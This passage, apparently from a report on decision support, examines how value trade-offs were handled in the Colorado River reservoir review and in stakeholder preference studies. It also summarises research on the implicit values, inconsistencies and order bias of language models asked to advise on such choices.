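(Supply Driven has two figures for Lake Mead because the bureau tested two ways of sharing cuts among Lower Basin users.)

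Some of these findings matter whatever a reader values, because they show what the plans can't deliver. Returning to the old practice fails at Lake Powell in 96 percent of the futures, so a party that wants small cuts can't also expect a safe reservoir. The final statement also shows that none of the alternatives can do much in an extreme drought. If the river averages less than 10 million acre-feet over the decade, Lake Mead spends 49 percent of months below 975 feet under the preferred alternative, 56 percent under Maximum Operational Flexibility and 59 percent under Enhanced Coordination.

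The comparison also depends on which columns the table includes. Without the last column, which covers releases, Enhanced Coordination beats the preferred alternative on every measure, with a smaller maximum cut and better protection for both lakes. It does worse on releases because it protects Powell by sending less water downstream. Its smaller maximum cut is also misleading, because its cuts begin at 1.3 million acre-feet when the two lakes are still 60 percent full. The bureau found that the preferred alternative imposes smaller average cuts than similarly protective alternatives in a drought like the worst on record.

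Here too, the most robust option depends on the measure of robustness. Maximum Operational Flexibility keeps Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in the most futures, but Enhanced Coordination gives the lake its highest median level in critically dry conditions.

### The public web tool

The bureau and the company Virga Labs launched a website in November 2023 that let anyone run a similar analysis. Users could choose from hundreds of strategies for cutting deliveries and releasing water, or design their own. They set their own performance requirements. The site simulated each new strategy in thousands of futures and reported how robust it was and the conditions under which it failed. The bureau ran six training webinars in 2023 for states, tribes, cities, irrigation districts, campaign groups and Mexico.

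By November 2025, 791 people had registered and users had created 356 custom strategies. The final statement reports more than 500 strategies entered by the time access ended in March 2026, though it may count them differently. These are small numbers for a river that serves 40 million people, but water managers and campaigners could use the tool on behalf of many others.

The Bureau of Reclamation says the tool played a major role in shaping the cuts and the Lake Powell releases in the Maximum Operational Flexibility alternative. The tool also helped the bureau, the National Park Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service agree on the performance goals behind Lake Powell's operation in the Enhanced Coordination alternative. Both alternatives were in the official comparison and did well at protecting Lake Powell, which is better evidence of the tool's influence than its number of users.

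Unlike a fixed ranking, the tool let a fishing guide who thought 3,500 feet was the wrong threshold enter another and see which strategies still qualified. But the bureau did not treat use of the site as formal input, and the influence it describes came through conservation groups and federal agencies. The registration figures don't show whether anyone changed their mind or whether users from the two basins came closer to agreeing.

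### Who decided what was acceptable

The bureau set the goals for river flows and water deliveries itself. For other resources it worked with outside experts, holding three to six meetings on each resource starting in May 2024. It names federal agencies, a federal research centre for the Grand Canyon, and consultants as participants. States and tribes took part in the training and commented on the alternatives, but the bureau doesn't name them among those who set the thresholds.

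This differs from Singh and colleagues' procedure, in which the parties state their thresholds after seeing the trade-offs. Experts are the right people to ask how warm the water can get before fish die, but how often that may happen in exchange for more electricity is a value choice, and setting the frequency in each goal means making that choice.

The goal of keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet has a good engineering reason behind the level, but the requirement that the lake stay above it in 100 percent of months is more debatable, because a future with one bad month then counts the same as a future with ten bad years. The final statement partly corrects for this by also reporting the percentage of months the lake stays above 3,500 feet. In a critically dry decade, that figure is 62 percent under the preferred alternative, compared with 35 percent under Supply Driven and 20 percent under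 Basic Coordination.

The bureau says it based its minimum levels of performance on the views of experts, the severity of a failure, historical data, and what people could reasonably expect if current operations and recent hydrology continued. The last two make the past a standard for the future. A tribe that has never been able to use all the water it has a right to might not accept that standard, because an alternative could score acceptably while leaving the tribe no better off.

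### Whose water the cuts would take

The final statement's summary of trade-offs uses five measures, one of which is the average yearly cut to the Lower Basin. This measure adds together the water lost by different users, so an acre-foot lost by Phoenix counts the same as one lost by a Californian farm. It is therefore a weighted objective with equal weights, although nobody entered any weights.

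The Bureau of Reclamation's *Description of Alternatives* (2026), a chapter of the final statement, has the percentages needed to look behind the total. For 2027 and 2028, the bureau modelled a way of sharing cuts that the Lower Basin states had proposed. From 2029 it assumed that cuts would follow legal priority, under which users with older rights lose water last, unless the states agree otherwise. A cut of 1.5 million acre-feet would fall as follows:

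| Party | States' proposal, 2027–2028 | Legal priority, from 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 760,000 | 1,161,000 |
| California | 440,000 | 0 |
| Nevada | 50,000 | 89,000 |
| Mexico (assumed for modelling) | 250,000 | 250,000 |

The total is the same in both columns, but under legal priority Arizona loses about 400,000 acre-feet more and California loses nothing. The bureau analysed these shares in detail elsewhere in the statement, but a delegate who looked only at the summary would miss the main reason for Arizona and California to disagree.

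### Which alternatives made the list

Both basins submitted proposals in March 2024 and revised them the following winter. The bureau ran preliminary models and concluded that neither basin's proposal offered an adequate basis for operating the two reservoirs together, so it listed neither as an alternative. It included Supply Driven because all seven states were considering the idea in 2025. The draft was already out by the time the states had moved on from that idea.

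The bureau had practical reasons for leaving out incomplete proposals. But if it had put them through the same tests, each basin could have seen the futures in which its own plan failed, and the other basin could have checked the results. RAND did something similar for the Californian water agency when it stress-tested the agency's own plan. An advisor that rejects a party's proposal before the main comparison should at least publish the results that led to the rejection.

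The list also puts most of the burden on the Lower Basin. Planned cuts there range from 0.6 million to 4 million acre-feet, including the assumed cuts to Mexico. Only some alternatives include water savings by the Upper Basin, and these amount to a few hundred thousand acre-feet. Under the preferred alternative, they are voluntary and limited to 200,000. A reader can compare many sizes of cut for Arizona but can't see what would happen if Colorado and Utah gave up a million acre-feet.

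There are legal reasons for this. The Secretary has direct authority over deliveries from Lake Mead, and the bureau treated specific measures to save water in the Upper Basin as outside the scope of the statement. The Upper Basin states would add that their users already lose water in dry years without being ordered to cut back. Even so, before the simulations began, the framing of the problem had settled part of the dispute over who should give up water.

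### Which uncertainties the analysts varied

The main analysis varied the river's flow and the starting level of the reservoirs. It used one schedule for future demand in the Upper Basin, which the Upper Basin states and their commission had supplied. The schedule rises from 5.46 million acre-feet in 2027 to 5.99 million in 2060. Actual use over the previous ten years averaged 3.77 million, not counting evaporation from reservoirs. (The model allows less use than the schedule asks for when there isn't enough water, so the gap is smaller in practice.)

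The Bureau of Reclamation's *Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), another appendix to the draft, tested five other levels of demand. For most alternatives, the level of demand changed robustness at Lake Powell by 6 to 13 percentage points. Supply Driven's robustness there fell from 62 percent of futures with demand steady at 4.5 million acre-feet to 19 percent with demand at 6 million. Its robustness at Lake Mead stayed at 71 percent at every level of demand tested.

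The contrast follows from the release rule. Under Supply Driven, the amount Powell sends downstream depends on the river's natural flow, which is the estimated flow if nobody upstream had taken any water. If the Upper Basin uses more, Powell still has to release the same amount, so its level falls. Growth in Upper Basin water use therefore endangers the Upper Basin's own reservoir and leaves Lake Mead largely unaffected.

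The level of demand is partly a forecast and partly a claim about rights. Someone in Arizona might say that the states' schedule reserves water for growth that may never happen, and someone in Wyoming might answer that a lower figure would give up water the Compact promised. The bureau says its analysis doesn't determine how much water the Upper Basin may legally use. But the draft's main robustness score for Supply Driven, 24 percent, depends on the states' figure. At 4.5 million acre-feet, the same alternative succeeds in most futures. An advisor that reported only the main score would have taken a side in this dispute, perhaps inadvertently.

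The choice of streamflows also matters. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes how analysts chose 400 streamflow traces. They took 200 from recent records, climate projections and a set with a long-term drying trend. An algorithm then picked the other 200 from two larger collections, selecting the traces that differed most from those already chosen. Before it picked the last 150, the analysts removed 996 very wet traces from a pool of 5,600 because they considered the high flows dubious and didn't want them to make the whole set wetter. They describe no similar filter for very dry traces.

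Their caution is understandable after 25 years of drought, but it means that 58 percent isn't the probability that Lake Powell will be safe. The bureau uses the scores mainly to rank alternatives. The dividing lines are less sensitive to the selection but still depend on it to some extent. Restoring the very wet traces would add futures in which Lake Powell does well, so an alternative would reach 90 percent success at a somewhat lower flow.

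The analysts used 15 statistics to search for droughts that would make an alternative fail. None of these statistics was a value weight, so the search did not look for values that would make a party reject an alternative.

### A choice without a stated rule

The Bureau of Reclamation justifies the preferred alternative on the grounds that it "appropriately balances the inherent system tradeoffs". Readers can check part of this claim. In a drought like the worst on record, the alternative protects the reservoirs about as well as the most protective alternatives do, with average cuts similar to those under Supply Driven. In drier conditions, it releases more water than Enhanced Coordination and protects Lake Powell less. It is harder to check whether this balance is appropriate, because the bureau gives no weights or decision rule.

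The scores do show what requirements would lead someone to choose the preferred alternative. Suppose a council of the seven states required Lake Powell to stay above 3,500 feet in at least half of the futures, and releases of at least 6 million acre-feet in critically dry conditions. Only the preferred alternative would pass. If the council raised the first requirement to 60 percent of futures, no alternative would pass. If it instead lowered the release requirement to 5.5 million acre-feet, Maximum Operational Flexibility would also pass, with much better protection for Powell. The bureau could have published a few statements like these next to its conclusion so that readers could argue about the requirements.

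The simulated version is also only an example of what the framework allows. The Secretary can cut Lower Basin deliveries by up to 3 million acre-feet and release between 5 million and 12 million from Lake Powell. The 58 percent score is for one set of rules within those ranges, and later rules could do better or worse. The framework therefore leaves much of the choice between values for later. The bureau plans to consult the parties before each new set of rules and give priority to any recommendation they agree on, but the Secretary decides if they don't agree.

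Frequent revision makes sense for a river whose flow nobody can predict, and it gives the states more chances to make a deal. But the parties must renegotiate the same dispute every two years. The bureau had not yet added the preferred alternative when the draft's comment period ended in March 2026, so the public could not comment on it then.

### The decision and the reactions

Secretary Doug Burgum signed the decision and the first rules, which cover 2027 and 2028, on August 21, 2026. Both lakes had reached record lows in the weeks before. *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) describes the rules as combining ideas from both basins and the tribes.

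Nevada sued three days later. Heath (2026) reported in *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already meager' Colorado River water allocation* that the state's allocation of 300,000 acre-feet could shrink by as much as 213,556 acre-feet, or 71 percent. That is close to Nevada's share, under legal priority, of the largest cut the bureau modelled, so the bureau's analysis had at least shown how much water the state could lose. Nevada argues that a flawed review and analysis threaten to put the shortages on the three Lower Basin states, according to Law360's *Nevada Challenges Feds' Plan For Colorado River Shortages*.

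Myskow (2026) reported in *Arizona Joins Lawsuit Challenging the Federal Government's Plan for the Colorado River* that Arizona moved to join the case in October, alleging that the cuts would devastate its economy. The Central Arizona Project, which supplies the state's most populated areas, did the same later that month. Its general manager, Brenda Burman, said the government had disregarded the Compact and other laws.

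These challenges all came from the Lower Basin, which would bear most of the planned cuts. The Upper Basin states had argued for their position in their own proposals, most recently in May 2026. The final framework keeps their contribution voluntary but lets the Secretary draw on federal reservoirs upstream of Lake Powell to protect the dam.

The tribes had told the bureau that the existing approach did not adequately address their interests, needs and fundamental rights. The modelled version of the preferred alternative includes a federally managed pool of up to a million acre-feet in Lake Mead, based partly on ideas from a group of tribes. It also lets tribes store water they have saved. But the bureau notes that some of these arrangements may need new legal authority, so including the tribes' ideas in the simulations does not guarantee that they will get the benefits.

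The *Conservation Groups’ Joint Comment Letter* on the draft urged the bureau to build a new alternative from the elements that the analysis showed to work, rather than pick one of those listed. The bureau did write a new alternative. However, the letter also warned against substituting emergency management for planning ahead and asked for incentives to reduce overall water use. The groups could reasonably question whether rules that change every two years meet these requests.

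The methods may have helped even though the states failed to agree. The states might have been even further apart without them, but there was no comparable negotiation to test this. The bureau believes the work strengthened relationships across the basin, but it offers no measurements to support this. Some of the disagreement is about what the Compact requires, which better simulations could not have resolved. A model can calculate the effects of each reading, but it can't determine which one is correct.

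The court may settle some of those legal questions. In early November the federal government asked for more time to respond to the lawsuit (Klepp, 2026, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*). Meanwhile, the Central Arizona Project was still trying to finalise an agreement with California and Nevada on water supplies through 2028 (Edwards, 2026, *Colorado River water fight escalates as Arizona heavyweight to join Trump lawsuit*).

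## What work with stakeholders shows

The Bureau of Reclamation counted the people who registered for its Colorado River web tool but did not record how they weighed water deliveries against reservoir levels. Researchers working on smaller decisions have asked people directly how they weigh competing goals, and in one Italian town, residents negotiated a plan.

### 691 ways to supply a campus

Ruhr University Bochum in Germany uses about as much energy as 12,000 households and aims to stop emitting greenhouse gases by 2045. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) looked for energy supply plans that the people involved would want. They first interviewed 16 people, including managers, student and staff representatives, utility companies, energy experts and a climate group, about their aims. They turned the answers into 11 measurable objectives,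 such as running costs, exposure to energy price swings, and the number of truck deliveries to the campus.

A computer model then found the cheapest decarbonised way to meet the university's demand. Many planning studies stop there, but a cost model leaves out much of what people care about, so a slightly dearer plan may suit them better. Bergup and colleagues searched for such plans with a technique called modelling to generate alternatives:

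1. Set a limit on cost, such as 10 percent above the cheapest plan.
2. Pick a group of technologies that strongly affect one objective, such as those that need the most truck deliveries.
3. Find the plan within the cost limit that uses this group as much as possible, and the plan that uses it as little as possible.
4. Do the same for technologies that hardly affect the objective, then move on to the other objectives and cost limits.

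With limits of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30 percent, this produced 691 plans, including the cheapest and some duplicates. The list isn't a Pareto set, because one plan on it may beat another on all 11 objectives.

### What people said about weighted sums

Twelve of the 16 gave a second interview about their preferences. Two of them answered jointly, which left 11 sets of answers. Neither utility-company representative took part in this round, so the rankings don't include the companies' preferences.

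The researchers elicited value weights with the swing method. The interviewee imagines a plan that does as badly as possible on every objective, says which objective they would most like to raise from its worst level to its best, and rates the other improvements against that one. The worst and best levels came from the 691 plans, so each weight referred to a specific improvement, unlike a supply weight of 0.55 given without a range.

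The interviewers also asked whether a gain on one objective could make up for a poor result on another, as a weighted sum assumes. Most interviewees rejected this. Bergup and colleagues therefore replaced the weighted sum with a power mean:

V = (w₁v₁^γ + w₂v₂^γ + … + w_d v_d^γ)^(1/γ)

Each v is a result rescaled to between 0 and 1. If γ is 1, the formula is the ordinary weighted sum. As γ falls, a very low score on any one objective lowers the total more. The researchers set γ at 0.2 and tested other values.

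The change would affect which reservoir plan is recommended. With the engineers' scores divided by 100 and a supply weight of 0.6, plan A scores 0.52, plan B 0.59 and plan C 0.57. Plan B, which could never come first under a weighted sum, now does so at any supply weight between about 0.57 and 0.70. If the townspeople think as the interviewees in Bochum did, an advisor that uses a weighted sum misrepresents them even when it has their weights right. But γ is also a value judgement, so an advisor would have to disclose it along with the weights.

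One interviewee declined to weight the environmental objectives, explaining that long experience in the field made it hard to generalise from the chosen measures. The analysis then describes this person as giving the environment a low weight, which mistakes an inability to answer for little concern. Flanigan and Si's "I can't decide" option was meant to prevent this kind of error.

### Why the cheapest plan was nobody's favourite

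Bergup and colleagues ranked all 691 plans for each set of preferences. The cheapest plan ranked between 50th and 200th, depending on whose preferences they used. Most interviewees gave economic performance the highest weight, but they also cared about price swings and the environment, and they distinguished the cost of building a system from the cost of running it. A deep geothermal plant, for example, is expensive to build but cheap to run, and it protects the university from price swings. The plant ran at full capacity in every plan in everyone's top 10 percent.

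| Technology | Role in each person's top 10 percent of plans |
|---|---|
| Deep geothermal plant, waste heat from the data centre | Full capacity for everyone |
| Air-water heat pumps for cooling | Used by everyone, for at least 56% of cooling |
| Biowaste heat and power plant, pellet boiler, groundwater heat pumps | In every top plan for about eight people; the others also favoured some plans without them |
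| Biomethane boiler, air-water heat pumps for heating | Common for some people, rare or absent for others |

The main dispute was whether to meet the remaining heat demand with electricity or biomass. Two people who worried about price swings leaned towards pellets and away from electric heat pumps. Another, who gave a high weight to investment costs, leaned towards the biomethane boiler, which is cheap to build. These differences didn't follow institutional lines, since people from different parts of the university had similar rankings. An advisor that assigned one set of weights to "the students" and another to "the management" could have missed this division.

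The researchers conclude that stakeholders seem willing to pay more for other benefits. But they inferred this from the preferences, and no stakeholder had to approve a higher energy bill. The cheapest plan may also be better than its ranks suggest. Many plans had similar scores, so the 100th may be only slightly worse than the first, and the cheapest ranked above about 70 percent of the plans for every stakeholder.

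### How the shortlist can settle the answer

No plan ranked in the top 10 percent for all 11 people, and Bergup and colleagues report a lack of clear consensus. However, the cheapest plan ranked about 200th or better for everyone, so it would have been on every list if the cutoff had been 30 percent, or 207 plans. An advisor could use the same rankings to report either that nobody agrees or that everyone can accept the cheapest plan. Neither claim would be justified, because the interviewees hadn't said how low a plan could rank and still be acceptable to them.

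The researchers made other choices that affected the list. They based the 30 percent cost cap on earlier research. Several interviewees called technical reliability an important objective, but the energy model didn't cover it, so it had no effect on the rankings. The researchers also left out a heat store and heat from a nearby wastewater plant because they lacked data on them. Bergup and colleagues disclose all of this in their paper, but a council that saw only the final chart would have no reason to ask about a heat store.

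Showing people every plan isn't a good alternative. According to Bergup and colleagues, participants in an earlier study by Esser and colleagues, who built the campus model, found the large set of plans hard to interpret. Osika and colleagues cite a finding that decision-makers can consider only a limited number of dimensions at once. They also cite research suggesting that people often work out their preferences only when they have to choose. If so, a filter can influence what people want as well as what they see. A council that sees only plans A and C may come to think of the decision as a choice between the town and the river, which it might not do if it also saw B.

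An advisor can limit this by letting people change the filter and reporting which conclusions still hold when they do. In Bochum, that would mean recomputing the table of technologies with cuts of 5, 20 and 30 percent. If the geothermal plant stayed at full capacity each time, the university could be more confident in it.

### Learning weights from pairs of results

In the heart transplant study, Zilberstein and colleagues avoided long lists by showing participants two options at a time, each with six measures of results for the whole allocation system. In one example, the second option had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list and added 0.7 years of life per donor heart. But it had 95 fewer transplants a year, and 55 fewer for patients from disadvantaged communities. Participants could choose either option or answer that the two were too close to call.

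The program tracks every set of weights that fits a person's answers so far, allowing for small errors. For the next question, it picks a set near the middle of these and builds two options that score equally under it. Either answer rules out a large share of the remaining sets. After up to 30 questions, a second procedure narrows the weights further until the estimate is precise enough. Because the options are hypothetical, participants state their priorities without learning which trade-offs the system really faces.

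The participants were real people, but they were few and unrepresentative. The researchers recruited through academic communities, and 14 of the 26 people who finished had doctorates. Another 22 quit, after about eight questions on average, and the researchers excluded them. People waiting for a heart transplant may have different priorities from those who finished, and so may the people who quit.

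The researchers then asked each participant ten more questions to test the learned weights. The weights predicted 76 percent of the answers, or 80 percent excluding questions that people found too close to call. Thirteen participants had also explained some of their choices in writing. For this group, the weighted sum predicted 82 percent of answers, while the best language model, which was also given the explanations, predicted 79 percent.

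This finding seems to conflict with Bochum, where people rejected weighted sums. But Zilberstein and colleagues compared the weighted sum only with language models, not with a formula such as the power mean. A weighted sum can also predict most choices but fail when one result is very bad, which may be when the choice matters most.

### What averaging the weights does

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the 26 sets of weights into one. Years of life gained got 0.37, survival on the waiting list got 0.28, and transplants for patients who are biologically hard to match got 0.10. The standard deviation for that last weight was 0.16. Since weights can't be negative, a spread that wide means that a few participants gave the objective far more than 0.10, and the average barely reflects their view.

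Most of the resulting policy's improvement on the current rules, from 66 to 95 percent of the best possible score, didn't depend on asking anyone. A simple policy that gives each heart to the patient with the most predicted years to gain, and ignores the other five objectives, reached 92 percent. The learned weights made more difference to particular groups:

| Result | Current rules | Most years gained | Learned weights |
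|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, biologically hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Average distance a heart travels, in miles | 610 | 745 | 731 |

The simple policy leaves hard-to-match patients worse off than they are now, which an overall score of 92 percent would not have shown.

The researchers rejected minimax regret because they wanted weights that they could combine and reuse. In the reservoir example, C is the best of the original four plans for anyone with a supply weight below 4/7. A program that only minimises regret can stop asking questions once it has established that a councillor's weight is below that. But if the anglers then propose plan F, which is best for weights below about 0.36, the program has to question the councillor again, which would be unnecessary if it had already determined the weight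 itself.

In simulations, their method also needed fewer questions than an established minimax-regret method. But an average, unlike minimax regret, doesn't limit anyone's loss. Zilberstein and colleagues mention that other ways of combining weights, including ones designed for fairness, could replace the average. An advisor could also keep the 26 sets of weights separate and report each participant's regret under the final policy.

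### Keeping groups apart in an Italian town

Linnerooth-Bayer argues that eliciting objectives, agreeing on weights and finding a Pareto set won't work for the most contested problems, because people disagree about what the problem is. *Compromise not consensus* (Scolobig, Thompson and Linnerooth-Bayer, 2016) describes another approach, tried in Nocera Inferiore, a town in southern Italy at risk from landslides. Selected residents attended a series of meetings, and other activities were open to the public.

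Researchers grouped the views from 43 interviews into three accounts of the problem, which Linnerooth-Bayer summarises roughly as follows:

- People have over-industrialised the mountain, and the town should turn to hiking trails, parks and organic gardens.
- Rainfall is becoming more severe, and residents' safety requires at least some concrete holding ponds and barriers.
- Money is short, and the town should compare costs and benefits, which might mean moving the few homes in the most dangerous places.

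No single table of plans and weights could have represented these accounts fairly, because someone would first have had to decide whether moving homes was an option and whether a new park counted as a benefit.

Each participant chose the account closest to their own view, and each group then rewrote its account to fit its members better. Technical experts worked with each group separately to design a strategy consistent with its beliefs. The groups then negotiated a joint package of measures without the utopia-dystopia matrix, which Lempert and Turner developed later.

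The residents reached a compromise without agreeing on the cause of the risk. weADAPT's *Co-designed nature-based solution in Nocera Inferiore, Italy* dates the agreement to 2011. Tendering ran from 2012 to 2018, when construction of a nature-based scheme began. The start of construction seven years after the agreement suggests that the compromise had some lasting support, although the dates alone don't establish how closely the scheme follows it.

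The Italian evidence is better evidence about agreement than the energy and transplant studies, because the residents negotiated with each other. Bergup and colleagues only propose a joint workshop as a next step, and the transplant researchers combined people's weights by arithmetic. But the Italian evidence comes from people who designed the process, and no similar group tried to reach agreement without the separate meetings, so the residents might have compromised anyway. The experts also had considerable influence, since they supplied the technical options for each group to consider.

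An AI advisor could do part of the experts' work by developing the best plan it can for each group, judged by that group's own values. It would need to put equal effort into each plan. If it spent an hour on a plan for the group that wanted barriers and a minute on one for the group that wanted parks, the second group would start the negotiation with a worse plan and might not know why.

### Does the display change the choice?

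Controlled experiments can separate the effect of a display from other influences in a negotiation. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, used behavioural experiments and interviews with decision-makers to evaluate scenario discovery. Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives and a very uncertain future. All participants could explore many strategies with a decision support tool, one version of which presented the uncertainty as scenarios and the other as forecasts.

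Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often. Gong and colleagues attribute this largely to that group's attention to the worst futures. The result supports using scenarios if the aim is to avoid disasters. It also shows how a designer can steer a decision without hiding any options. For example, a water company that wanted the town to accept plan A, which does badly in a drought, would have reason to prefer the forecast version.

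The experiment varied how people saw the uncertainty, but not whether they saw the trade-offs between objectives. Nobody in it received a single recommendation instead of a set of options. The studies in Bochum and Nocera Inferiore and the transplant study didn't make that comparison either. These four studies therefore don't show whether seeing the trade-offs leads people to choose differently, understand the decision better, trust the advisor more or agree more often.

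Researchers could test this using the reservoir example, with pairs of participants in which one plays the company and the other the anglers. Some pairs would receive only the advice to adopt plan A. Others would see plans A, B and C and learn that the advice switches from A to C at a supply weight of 4/7. Researchers could then record which plan each pair chose, whether both people could explain what they disagreed about, and how far they trusted the advisor. A second round would show whether participants playing the company start to overstate the weight they give supply once they know where the advice switches.

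## What tests of AI systems show

In the experiment just described, the researchers would know the weight at which the advisor's recommendation switches. A council that asks a chatbot to compare plans A and C usually doesn't know that weight, and the answer may depend on which chatbot it asks or which plan it mentions first. Researchers have tested language models for both problems, mostly on tasks much simpler than running a reservoir.

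### Values in everyday answers

In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) gave 30 small tasks to six language models and 100 American crowdworkers. The tasks included choosing a flight, dividing a class into study groups and working out a restaurant bill with a tip. Each task involved a value that the instructions didn't ask anyone to consider. The flights, for example, had different carbon emissions. Each model did every task 100 times so that the researchers could compare the spread of its answers with the spread of the crowdworkers' answers.

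The models differed significantly from one another on 27 of the 30 jobs, and versions from the same family often disagreed. At least one model differed from the people on every job, and all six did on 21 jobs. Three quarters of the people paid 11 percent more for a fruit basket from a farmers' market than from a chain store, while most of the models rarely did. Anyone who pays the extra values buying from the market at 11 percent or more of the chain's price, so the choice implies a value weight that nobody has stated.

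The people's answers aren't a standard of correctness, since a careful shopper may have good reasons to use the chain. A statistically significant difference can also be small. The researchers collected the main data in August and September 2024, so newer models may lean differently. For planning advice, the differences between models matter more than the gap between models and people. If the water company and the anglers ask different chatbots, they may get the same hydrology but different value judgements, and neither side will find a setting that explains the difference.

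Different models can also favour the same values. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) took 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums and had GPT-4o name the main value behind each option. In a dilemma about moving to a city or staying in a small town, it named fulfilment for moving and stability for staying. The team grouped the 2,288 different labels under four headings: exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection. Three models then chose an option in each dilemma.

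A heading's pairwise win rate against another is the share of dilemmas between the two in which the model chose it. Its overall win rate is the average of its three pairwise rates. Across models and forums, exploration and growth consistently came out ahead of benevolence and connection. A user who checked one chatbot's advice against another's would probably not notice this, because the second would lean the same way.

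A win rate is not a value weight, though. It counts a dilemma about a job abroad and one about a dinner invitation equally, regardless of the stakes. It also depends on which dilemmas people post. If most are about friendships that are going badly, the option linked to growth may often be the better one.

A planner can instead measure how a chatbot weighs supply against river health in the decision at hand. She could ask it many times to choose between plans A and C, presenting them in both orders and varying A's river score. Suppose it chooses C when A's river score is below 35 and A when it is above 35. At 35, the chatbot treats 45 extra points of supply as equal to 45 extra points of river health, which corresponds to a supply weight of 0.5.

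### What models say about their own values

Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Are We Aligned?*, found that chatbots' answers about what they value are a poor guide to how they rank options. They asked models to pick the five most important of 12 values for responsible AI, then to rate values in four settings (medicine, banking, marketing and streaming) and to resolve conflicts between values. Eight models then ranked requirements for software in the same four settings, and the rankings were inconsistent with the values the models had claimed to hold.

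The models' stated values also depended on the question. When those eight models picked their top five values, they included safety in 98 percent of runs, and performance wasn't in the top five. When they rated values in specific settings, performance ranked first and safety second to last. Part of this difference is reasonable, because safety matters less for a music service than for a glucose monitor. But a council that asked only the general question would expect the advisor to put safety ahead of performance, and the advisor might not do so in a specific case.

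Giving the model explicit weights doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes a system in which language models debate contested questions. An adjudicator scores the arguments separately on logic and ethics, and the user decides how much each score counts. Giovannelli and Kent warn that setting a score's weight to zero removes only its direct effect on the verdict, because values the models absorbed from training text and human feedback still shape what they write. They base this warning on earlier research and did not measure the effect themselves.

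In the reservoir case, a weight of zero on the river removes the river from the sum if a spreadsheet does the arithmetic. But if a language model proposed the plans or estimated their scores, its biases could have affected the table before anyone applied a weight. For example, it might have suggested five ways to protect fish and only one way to store more water.

### Asking language models for weights

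Some developers now want language models to supply the value weights. Interviewing patients, doctors and managers is slow, while a model playing each of these roles can return weights in seconds. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, developed LLM-PADA, a procedure for auditing such weights before anyone uses them. It checks whether the weights respond to circumstances, differ between roles, and stay stable when the questions are asked differently. It then tests whether the remaining uncertainty would change a decision. It doesn't check whether the weights match those of real patients or staff.

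The first test concerned appointments at an outpatient clinic. Three agents, all running on the small model Qwen3.5-4B, played an intake worker, a doctor and a scheduler. Each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime from 1 to 9. The researchers divided each rating by the sum of the three to get value weights.

The ratings looked sensible at first. When the description of the clinic showed longer waits, all three agents rated waiting as more important, by about 0.6 points on average. When it showed a later hour and more overtime, they raised the rating for overtime by about 2.5 points. Each agent also gave more weight to its own role's concern than the other two did, in all 12 comparisons (three roles under four conditions).

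The agents then discussed their ratings for three rounds. When they exchanged only numbers, the role differences clearly persisted in 3 of the 12 comparisons and reversed in 6. When they also exchanged arguments, the differences persisted in 1 and reversed in 3, and the rest were unclear. The response to longer waits fell from about 0.6 points to 0.3 with numbers alone and 0.2 with arguments. The agents' weights didn't always move closer together. In the overtime condition, they ended up about twice as far apart as they started.

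A record of the arguments suggests one reason. In the second and third rounds, 96 percent of valid turns cited another agent's argument. But when the clinic had long waits, only 9 percent of valid turns cited the waiting time. A council reading a transcript might see three parties engaging with each other's points, even though the "doctor" might by then care less about overtime than the others did.

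Moving each agent's ratings part of the way towards the average kept all 12 role differences. The formula guarantees this because it shrinks the gaps without changing the order, so the result can't be used to judge the quality of the original ratings. But it does show that the discussion lost information that the formula would have kept.

### Weights inferred from choices

In the second test, Boresta and colleagues asked agents for choices instead of numbers. A hospital emergency department can open a separate unit for minor injuries, which shortens waits but needs staff. An earlier simulation had produced 11 opening plans for the unit, none of which beat another on both waiting time and opening hours. Agents playing a patient, a physician and an operations manager chose between two of these plans at a time, and saw each pair in both orders.

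The researchers fitted this formula to each agent's choices:

P(choose the plan with the shorter wait) = σ(aΔw − bΔc + γz).

Here Δw is the plan's advantage in waiting time, Δc is its extra opening hours, and z is 1 if the plan came first and −1 if it came second. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The weight on waiting time is a ÷ (a + b), and γ measures how much coming first affects the choice. The team also tested five pairs in which one plan was better on both waiting time and opening hours.

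| Model and role | Same choice in both orders | Chose the plan better on both counts | Weight on waiting time (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, patient | 26% | 7 of 10 | 0.70 (0 to 1) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, physician | 19% | 9 of 10 | 1.00 (0 to 1) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, operations | 23% | 8 of 10 | 1.00 (0.55 to 1) |
| Qwen3.5-27B, patient | 35% | 10 of 10 | 0.75 (0.71 to 1) |
| Qwen3.5-27B, physician | 29% | 10 of 10 | 0.72 (0.67 to 1) |
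| Qwen3.5-27B, operations | 61% | 10 of 10 | 0.64 (0.58 to 0.80) |

Five of the six agents chose the same plan in both orders less than half the time, which is worse than chance, because they kept picking whichever plan came first. Waiting times and opening hours helped to predict new choices better than the order alone for only two of the six agents, both on the larger model. An estimate that "patients put a weight of 0.70 on waiting" would therefore mostly reflect the order of the plans in the questions.

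Order matters less in some other tests. In the Reddit study, about 92.5 percent of choices stayed the same when Chen and colleagues reversed the options. That study used larger models and settings that allowed less randomness, and its options were actions in a story instead of two rows of numbers. A planner's table is more like the rows of numbers in the hospital test, so the hospital result is the more relevant warning, though stronger models may well do better on that test.

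### How uncertain weights change a plan

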